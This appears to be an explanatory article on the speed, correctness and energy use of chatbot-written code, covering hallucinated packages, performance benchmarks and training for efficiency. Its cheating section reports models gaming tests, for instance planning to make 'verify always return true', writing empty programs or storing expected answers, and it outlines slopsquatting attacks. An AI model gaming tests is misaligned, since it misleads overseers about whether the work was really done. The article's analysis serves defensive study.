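- **It gives wrong results.** For example, a function that counts the days between two dates forgets about leap years.
- **It calls something that doesn't exist**, such as an invented package or function.
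- **It works but wastes time or memory**, like the nested loops in the first section.

Unit tests usually catch calls to functions that don't exist and many wrong results, but they miss most inefficient code. They can also miss wrong results if the tests are small. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs by Grok 4.6 that simulate the motion of planets but start Jupiter in a slightly wrong position. Both passed the tests, which ran only short simulations, but after 15 million steps the error had grown beyond the tolerance.

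### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people share in public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A programmer installs a package with a command that contains its name. If a chatbot has invented the name, the command normally fails and the programmer loses a minute.

Anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed package name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore ask chatbots for code, note which package names they invent, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for people to install them. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

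Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. 43% of the invented names came back every time (IT Brew, *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations*, 2025), so an attacker can predict many of them.

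Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026:

| Model | Invented, share of packages named | Answers with an invented package, share of all answers | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
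| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, the worst rate of the five models. It also has the lowest rate of invented packages, but an answer without code can't contain one. If we leave those answers out, about 3.1% of the rest contain an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the five.

Commercial models have hardly improved on this measure, since the best one in the 2024 group, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as its commercial competitors, but small open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Retrieving relevant information for the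 models before they answered lowered this to 11.5%.

These rates are easy to get wrong. An evaluator who forgets that some modules come with Python and need no package would get 32.3% instead of 24.7%. Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct code as wrong because a module and its package can have different names (the package PyYAML is imported with `import yaml`). Correcting such mistakes and checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

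Checking that a suggested package exists can also miss bad suggestions. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

So far, attackers seem to exploit few of these invented package names. Churilov found that all five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several chatbots. But only about 1% of invented names had been registered six months later, and names on a list that had accidentally become public were no more likely to be registered. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once been used for malware that the registries later removed, and after the experiment someone published malware under one invented name.

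### Two correct programs for one problem

Wasteful code is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong at first. Suppose a user wants a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given target. A chatbot could write either of these:

```python
def has_pair_loops(numbers, target):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target:
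                return True
    return False

def has_pair_table(numbers, target):
    seen = set()
    for x in numbers:
        if target - x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

The first function tries every pair. The second stores the numbers it has already passed in a hash table and checks whether the one that would complete the pair is among them. A hash table uses each value to calculate where to store it, so a look-up takes about the same time however many values the table holds.

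Both functions take longest when no pair fits. For a list of $n$ different numbers, the nested loops then make $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons and the hash table needs $n$ look-ups. To turn these counts into times, assume 50 nanoseconds for a comparison and 100 nanoseconds for a look-up and storing the number:

| Items | Comparisons (loops) | Look-ups (table) | Time (loops) | Time (table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
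| 10 | 45 | 10 | 2.3 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | 25 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 hours | 0.1 seconds |

A typical unit test uses a list of about ten items. At that size, the two functions' running times differ by roughly a millionth of a second, far less than Python needs to start up, so random variation between runs would hide the difference. Both functions would pass even a test with 1,000 items and a one-second limit. A test in which the first two numbers are the answer wouldn't show which function is slower at any size, because both would stop almost immediately.

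The faster function may need tens of megabytes of memory to store a million numbers, while the nested loops need almost none.

### What the first speed tests reported

Benchmarks of code speed usually compare a chatbot's program with a canonical solution, a reference program for the same problem. They check that the chatbot's program is correct, then time both programs.

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. EffiBench (2024) took 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews, and used solutions by the site's users as the baseline. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, reports that GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long to run as the human solutions on average. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 2.59 times for the best open model,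 StarCoder2-15B. Only correct programs count, so a model that solves fewer problems is measured on a different and perhaps easier set. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that StarCoder2 wrote faster code than GPT-4.

Mercury (2024) scores a correct program by comparing its running time with those of past LeetCode submissions. Models scored clearly lower on this measure than on pass rate. EvalPerf (2024), which uses inputs chosen to take a lot of computation, concluded that "the scaling law fails to account for code efficiency", meaning that larger models didn't reliably write faster code.

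Islam and colleagues (2025) later found a smaller gap on 298 LeetCode problems that all 20 models they tested had solved. The canonical solutions took 74 milliseconds on average. DeepSeek-V3's programs took 76 milliseconds, and those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, took 148.

EffiBench-X (2025) extended the comparison from Python to C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. Kadam quotes its conclusion that models "consistently underperform human experts in efficiency". The gaps were larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript, so results for Python alone may understate the gap in some other languages.

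### Faster reference programs that weren't faster

Some of these benchmarks also contain a second reference program for each problem, meant to be faster than the canonical solution. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used these pairs to test the benchmarks themselves. A benchmark can't be trusted to rank chatbots by the speed of their code if its measurements don't show which of its own two programs is faster.

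They took 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks, including Enamel, which is based on a well-known set of short programming exercises called HumanEval. They ran both programs 30 times on each task with the benchmark's own tests, and then used a statistical test to check whether the supposedly faster program tended to take less time:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per program in the original benchmark | "Faster" program significantly faster |
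|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |
| All | 1,538 | | 94 (6.1%) |

Most of the 94 significant differences are probably real. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about 77 significant results in 1,538 tasks, but 92 of the 94 differences were large, and chance rarely produces large differences when each program runs 30 times.

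Le and colleagues then examined 308 of the other 1,444 tasks by hand and found two explanations. In 99, the second program had no meaningful improvement. Fifteen were identical to the canonical solution, and most of the others had only cosmetic changes, such as new variable names. One from Mercury put the same conditions in a different order. Such a program can still look faster by chance if it is timed only once.

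In the remaining 209 tasks, the second program did use a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests were too small to show it. One Enamel task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The canonical solution tries every group of three, while the improved one uses a hash table. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, for which the canonical solution makes at most 20 checks and the improved one 14. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the canonical solution would make up to about 166 million checks and the improved one about 500,000.

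EffiBench supplies 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks behind the 6.1% figure, and Le and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote EffiBench's second programs. An old chatbot's failure to beat good human solutions doesn't show that the tests are weak. But without EffiBench the share is still only 38 of 538, or 7.1%, so the criticism doesn't depend on it.

Emami and colleagues found faulty tests, also written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, for 122 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems. Some had wrong expected answers, and others contained no actual test.

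### What stronger tests reveal

Le and colleagues had language models write harder tests, such as strings of up to a million characters where the longest original one had ten. They ran these tests on the 1,345 tasks that had shown no significant difference and that they hadn't already ruled out by hand. About a quarter of the improved programs were significantly faster on the new tests. Even among the 209 tasks with a confirmed improvement, the tests revealed the improvement in fewer than half, so either the tests were still too weak for many problems or the improvements were too slight to matter.

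The new tests also changed the results for chatbots. This table shows how often a chatbot's program was significantly faster than the canonical solution, as a share of all 1,538 tasks:

| Model | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17.8% |

(The stronger tests here are the ones that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote. GPT-4o's gave similar results.)

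This is good evidence that the original tests had hidden some fast code, but not that chatbots write fast code in general. The statistical test checked only for improvements, so the other 56% of Claude's tasks can include programs that were much slower than the reference. Beating a canonical solution can also be easy. HumanEval's were written to be correct, and a program that avoids the triple loop above will be faster on any long list. Claude's result on EffiBench is more impressive, because there Claude beat LeetCode users' solutions on 445 of 1,000 problems.

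The criticism also does not refute the early reports of slow code. Small tests tend to hide differences in speed, so they are a poor explanation for a gap as large as GPT-4's 3.12. The criticism does undermine any finding that two programs are equally fast, because programs that take the same time on ten items may differ by hours on a million.

### Thirteen current models compared

The most recent comparison is PerfArena, published in November 2026. Rua and colleagues had 13 models write one program per problem in each of seven languages: C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript. They timed every correct program seven times on the same computer.

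The problems come in two sets. For the first, Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and kept the 99 with the largest gap in running time between users' slow and fast submissions. This excludes trivial tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, where all solutions take about the same time. The second set has ten heavy computations from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages, with inputs large enough that even C++ programs take about a second.

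These are the results for eight of the models. The running times are multiples of the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem and language:

| Model | Pass rate, LeetCode | Running time, LeetCode | Pass rate, heavy computations | Running time, heavy computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 1.73 | 100% | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 1.97 | 97.1% | 1.76 |
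| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 2.00 | 97.1% | 1.76 |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 2.72 | 90.0% | 2.82 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.1% | 2.10 | 31.4% | 2.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 2.32 | 78.6% | 3.91 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 1.94 | 92.9% | 2.14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 1.90 | 34.3% | 5.02 |

Pass rates were a poor predictor of speed here. Grok 4.6 solved 98.4% of the LeetCode tasks, more than Fable 5.1, but its programs were the slowest of all.

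The running times have the same weakness as the early EffiBench figures, because they cover only the tasks that each model solved. GPT-5.4-mini's 1.90 on LeetCode, the second-best figure, leaves out many of the hard problems because the model failed them. A fairer comparison pairs each model with GPT-6 Astra and uses only the tasks that both solved. The other models' code then took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on LeetCode, and 1.20 to 3.61 times as long on the heavy computations. GPT-5.4-mini's ratios were 1.23 and 3.61.

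No other model significantly beat GPT-6 Astra on time, energy or memory in either set. Claude Opus 5.5 came close on LeetCode. It led in Python and PHP, while GPT-6 Astra led in the other five languages. The models used similar amounts of memory on LeetCode, possibly because each language's own software uses most of it.

Even GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode programs took 73% longer on average than the fastest program from any of the 13 models. Part of that gap comes from the method, since the fastest of 13 attempts will usually beat any single attempt, even if all the models are equally good. Still, other chatbots wrote those faster programs on their first try.

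The gaps measured on LeetCode may also understate the real ones. Rua and colleagues took their inputs from tests meant for checking correctness, and a single run can last only microseconds. They ran each program many times to get a precise average, but the inputs were still small. The wider gaps on the heavy computations fit this explanation, although those problems are also harder, which could widen the gaps too.

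A speed test can also reward programs that avoid the work. One of the heavy computations builds many tree structures in memory and outputs a checksum. Four programs, three by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and one by GPT-5.5, calculated the checksum with a formula and built no trees, which made them 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built them. Claude Opus 5.5 sped up a Python program by having it compile and run C code. Rua and colleagues counted these five programs as correct but left them out of the speed rankings.

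### Why PerfArena can't say whether people write faster code

PerfArena has no human baseline. A running time of 1.00 is that of the fastest program any of these 13 models wrote, and an expert might write one ten times faster or fail to match it. Rua and colleagues looked for human solutions but found no suitable set. Their LeetCode source has human solutions only in Python, and many of the human programs in the Benchmarks Game depend on particular hardware and wouldn't run unchanged on their computer.

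LeetCode reports how a program's speed compares with other users' submissions, but its timings are too noisy for the comparison to be reliable. When Rua and colleagues submitted each program five times, the slowest time was typically 26% longer than the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times as long. Mercury's speed scores rely on LeetCode's records of past submissions, so they may have the same problem.

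The models' training data almost certainly also included these problems and many of the fastest published solutions. A chatbot that reproduces a fast solution to a famous problem may still write slow code for a new task.

Emami and colleagues recently compared smaller open models with human programmers. They repaired EffiBench's faulty tests and ran 11 models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, each in four configurations. The models measured their own programs and tried to improve them. In 42 of the 44 model configurations, the final code still used between 4% and 886% more energy than the human solutions. Energy isn't the same as time, but the two rose and fell together in PerfArena. The human solutions were among the most popular on LeetCode, so this compares chatbots with good programmers, not average ones.

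### Making a whole repository faster

A lot of software is slow even though none of its functions is slow on its own. Suppose a program prepares a report on 500 customers and sends the database a separate query for each one. If a query takes 10 milliseconds, the report takes five seconds, even though the function that fetches a customer is reasonable. A single query for all 500 might take a small fraction of that time. To fix the problem, a chatbot has to see how the parts of the program work together and change them without breaking anything else.

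Benchmarks such as GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency measure how well models speed up existing repositories, the collections of files that make up real software projects. Speeding up software is a different skill from repairing it. The leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs, by September 2026, according to Kadam, but a repair can pass that test and still be slow.

Kadam also ran 13 current models on a range of tests, including GSO and SWE-fficiency. The more capable models wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, but not more efficient. In PerfArena, models with higher pass rates wrote code that used significantly less energy on the ten heavy computations, but pass rate was not significantly linked to energy use or speed on the LeetCode problems.

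## Why chatbots write slow code and whether training for speed helps

Better programming ability alone doesn't seem to make a chatbot's code faster. Across the 13 models that Kadam compared, the share of new contest problems a model solved correlated strongly with its score on a security test (0.97), but only weakly with its speed scores on EvalPerf (0.22) and Mercury (0.15). With 13 models, the two speed correlations can't be distinguished from zero.

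### Three proposed causes

Rua and colleagues argue that models write slow code because they learn from human code, which seldom puts performance first. They don't test this explanation. A proper test would be to train the same model on two collections of programs that differ only in how fast they run.

According to one estimate, Android apps written by language models contain, relative to their size, about ten times as many performance anti-patterns (habits known to waste time or energy) as comparable apps written by people. If the models simply imitated typical human code, the two rates should be about equal. So either the models imitate the worse part of their training text, or something later in training adds to the problem.

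**Rewards count passed tests, not running time.** An experiment supports this explanation. Kadam used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Google's Gemma 4 to pass tests and avoid warnings from a static analyzer, a program that flags questionable code without running it. Given the same number of attempts, the trained models produced about a third fewer maintainability warnings than the untrained ones, but their EvalPerf speed scores changed by −2.0 and +2.1 points, both within the margin of error.

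Adding running time to the reward can help. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, report improvements of up to 100–200% over ordinary pass-or-fail training, depending on the criterion, in a setting with degraded timing measurements. They also changed the tests and the training algorithm, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

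**People who compare programs by reading them probably don't see how they scale.** The nested loops and the hash table from the previous section both look reasonable, and on a short list they seem equally fast. A labeler who reads both, or tries them on a small example, has little reason to prefer the faster one. This is an inference, because the studies of raters described earlier measured whether people noticed wrong answers, not slow code. Someone could test it by showing programmers pairs of correct programs, with and without timings on a large input, and recording which they prefer. This cause also matters less where developers train on checked rewards, because no person compares the programs.

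### Turning running time into a preference pair

A developer can train a model to write fast code by having it generate several programs for one problem, discarding those that fail the tests, and timing the rest. The developer then pairs up correct programs and applies the DPO loss, using running time instead of a labeler's judgment to mark the faster program in each pair as preferred.

The difficulty is that the same program takes a different time on each run, depending on what else the computer is doing. Suppose two correct programs give these timings, in milliseconds:

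| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 119 | 98 | 101 | 96 | 102 | 101 |
| Program B | 107 | 112 | 109 | 113 | 108 | 109 |

Program A is faster, but a developer who timed each program once would have recorded B as the preferred answer. The model would then learn to write code more like B.

Kadam cites measurements in which running time varied by about 12% from run to run. If the true times are 100 and 110 milliseconds, and each timing has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 12%, the label comes out reversed this often:

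| Timings averaged per program | Chance of a reversed label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.1% |

With 29% of the labels reversed, the mislabelled pairs cancel much of the effect of the correctly labelled ones. As a result, the average push towards the faster program at the start of DPO training is less than half as strong as it would be if all the labels were correct.

Emami and colleagues timed each program 60 times. Repetition doesn't help if something slows down every run of one program, such as an overheated processor, so they also waited 15 seconds between runs and started a run only when the processor was between 50 and 60 °C and its load was below 50%.

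Choosing problems with large differences in running time helps more. When Rua and colleagues selected LeetCode problems for PerfArena, they required a typical running time of at least 10 milliseconds and a gap of at least 10 milliseconds between fast and slow submissions. They also dropped problems whose timings were too coarse or unreliable, which left 886 of 1,973 problems. A developer who built training pairs from the whole collection would get many labels that mostly reflect noise.

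Counts of the instructions a processor executes are far more stable than timings, varying by about 0.03% in the measurements Kadam cites. But the counts don't include delays such as waiting for data from memory, so a program that executes fewer instructions isn't always faster.

### From preference pairs to rewards

The first attempts date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Code-Optimise had a model write its own solutions, labeled each as passed or failed and quick or slow, and trained the model on those labels. The training cut running times by a further 6% compared with a competitive baseline on problems like those in the training data, and by up to 3% on others. It also shortened the programs by up to 48% on one test.

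CodeDPO, from the same year, addressed the shortage of trustworthy tests. The model wrote both programs and tests, and the method scored them together. A program scored higher if it passed reliable tests, and a test scored higher if reliable programs passed it, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. CodeDPO then built some training pairs by comparing programs' correctness and others by comparing their running time.

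Afterburner (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in a loop where the model revises a program after seeing how it ran. The gains from SFT and DPO soon leveled off, but reinforcement learning kept improving the model, raising its pass rate from 47% to 62% and its chance of beating human submissions on efficiency from 31% to 45%. One likely reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs of programs, while reinforcement learning learns from measurements of new programs the model writes as it improves.

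One simple way to reward speed is to give a program 0 if it fails and, if it is correct, a higher score the faster it runs. Chambon and colleagues found that training this way produced programs that were barely faster, and more of them could be wrong. They blame noisy measurements, rewards that are too sparse, and instability in GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem.

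The usual form of GRPO shows how noise can take over. It converts the reward $R_i$ of each attempt into a training signal:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the attempts' rewards and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose all eight attempts are correct and use the same nested loops, so their timings differ only by chance. Then $s$ is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the differences. The attempt that happened to run fastest can get as strong a signal as a much better algorithm would get in another group.

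Chambon and colleagues' remedy has three stages. First, they built a set of problems with large speed tests and calibrated the environment that times the programs. Second, they combined correctness and speed in the reward, and used a simulator to predict which combinations were worth a full training run. Finally, they adapted GRPO to sparse and noisy rewards.

### Asking for fast code, or showing the model its timings

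Users can simply ask for efficient code, but this doesn't reliably work. When Kadam added an instruction naming the desired quality, EvalPerf scores from a single attempt fell on all four models he tested, by 0.2 to 5.7 points. The smallest drop is well within the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that the instruction didn't help.

Another option is to measure the program and give the model the results. Emami and colleagues used a method called EffiLearner, which works like this:

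1. The model writes a program.
2. A profiler runs it and records how much time and memory each line uses.
3. The model receives the program, the task, the tests and these measurements, and writes a revision.
4. If the revision passes the tests, it replaces the old program, and the cycle repeats a fixed number of times.

EffiLearner reported shorter running times across 22 models. The profile's measurements matter because a model that only criticizes its own code has no data on which part is slow. In the only direct test Kadam found, such self-criticism made programs less efficient. A profile can still miss slow code when the test inputs are too small, since even nested loops run quickly on a short list.

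### Which gains survive a common test

Kadam's re-evaluation, published in October 2026, tests these approaches on the same benchmarks to see whether they do better than drawing more samples. In "best-of-n" sampling, the model writes several programs, and a ranker picks one that passes the public examples and has few analyzer warnings.

These are EvalPerf scores based on instruction counts, where higher is better. Every method except the single attempt could use up to four model calls:

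| | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 78.1 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Quality instruction | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Self-criticism and revision | 75.3 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| Best of four | 77.0 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Margin of error | ±2.8 | ±2.0 | ±3.5 | ±2.7 |

None of these methods improved all four models. The quality instruction made two of them significantly worse.

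Kadam also compared 66 published techniques, including CodeDPO and Afterburner, on Gemma 4 31B. Twenty-two were meant to make code more efficient. All 22 produced faster programs than a single attempt did on EffiBench, which measures time, but only nine improved the EvalPerf score.

The efficiency techniques probably did make programs faster on EffiBench. If the gains were only noise, about half of the 44 techniques with other aims should also have produced faster programs there, but only two did. However, most of EffiBench's tests are too small to reveal a better algorithm, so the gains may come from small fixed savings that hardly matter on large inputs.

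No efficiency technique beat best-of-n on EvalPerf by more than the margin of error. This is disappointing, because best-of-n ranks programs without regard to speed. A more natural competitor would time several correct programs and keep the fastest, but Kadam found no peer-reviewed method that selects programs for efficiency.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to training because best-of-n used about four calls per problem, while CodeDPO needs only one after training. (Afterburner keeps its revision loop and used about four.) Three of the ten training techniques beat best-of-n with two calls on every measure they targeted, but none did so against the four-call version. These ten include techniques for security and readability, and the count ignores margins of error. Kadam also used only one mid-sized model, and the method by Chambon and colleagues wasn't among the 66. The results are therefore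 stronger evidence against the older techniques than against training for speed in general.

The effect on correctness depends on the test. On extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two old sets of short exercises, 58 of the 66 techniques solved fewer problems than a single attempt. On programming contests held after the model's training data ended, 57 solved more, though the differences were small. The old exercises may be in the training data, so the losses there may not occur on new problems. But the contest results are too imprecise to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

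Published studies are a poor guide to whether improving one quality of code makes it less correct. Kadam's review covers 628 studies of techniques for improving code quality. The techniques improved the quality they targeted in 561 results, but 161 of these didn't report correctness. In the other 400, correctness rose in 257, stayed about the same in 51, fell in 27 and varied between settings in 65.

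### Readability and cheating

Faster code isn't necessarily harder to read. The hash-table function is about as short as the nested loops. But Claude Opus 5.5's Python program that compiled and ran C code, mentioned earlier, would be harder for a Python programmer to maintain. It isn't known which case is more common, because only 15 of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review measured any quality that the training wasn't meant to improve. He found almost no evidence on trade-offs between speed and readability.

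Cheating is a better-documented problem. If a model has seen the test inputs, the fastest program it can write is often one that stores the expected outputs instead of computing them. Kadam describes a model, rewarded for quality alone, that learned to write empty programs or comments because the analyzer could find no flaws in them. An empty program would also score well if the reward measured only speed.

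Requiring correct output rules out an empty program but not one that returns stored answers. Kadam cites a training run at a leading developer in which a model planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". Kadam also cites a benchmark for detecting such tricks, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. A developer can make stored answers useless by timing programs on large, newly generated inputs and checking the outputs against a trusted solution. The environment must also prevent the program from accessing the code that checks it.

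### When optimization costs more energy than it saves

Running a large model to improve a program uses energy too. The optimization pays off once the program has run often enough:

$$N = \frac{E_{\text{optimization}}}{e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}}$$

$E_{\text{optimization}}$ is the energy used to optimize the program, and $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the energy the program uses per run before and after optimization. Emami and colleagues cite earlier work by Coignion and colleagues with very different break-even points. In one case, optimization cut the energy per run from 318 to 2.6 joules and broke even within 100 runs. In another, it saved 49% per run but needed 220,324 runs to break even.

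Coignion and colleagues compared each optimized program with the model's own first version. Emami and colleagues compared model code with human solutions, and all but two of their model configurations could never break even because their code used more energy than the human code. The other two needed about 3.4 million and 64 million runs to break even. A function that a busy server calls 1,000 times a second would reach those numbers in about an hour and 18 hours, respectively. A script that runs once a day would need more than 9,000 years to reach the lower number.

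These figures apply to smaller open models and to EffiBench's small inputs, where there is little energy to save. On a million items, replacing the nested loops with a hash table saves almost seven hours of computing per run. Optimization can also be made to use less energy, as halving the maximum length of the models' answers reduced their energy use by 13–69%.

Training a model to write fast code uses energy once, while a revision loop uses energy for every program. Once trained, the model can write fast code on its first attempt. Emami and colleagues didn't measure the energy used for training, so their results don't show how many programs such a model would have to write before the energy saved matched the energy used to train it.
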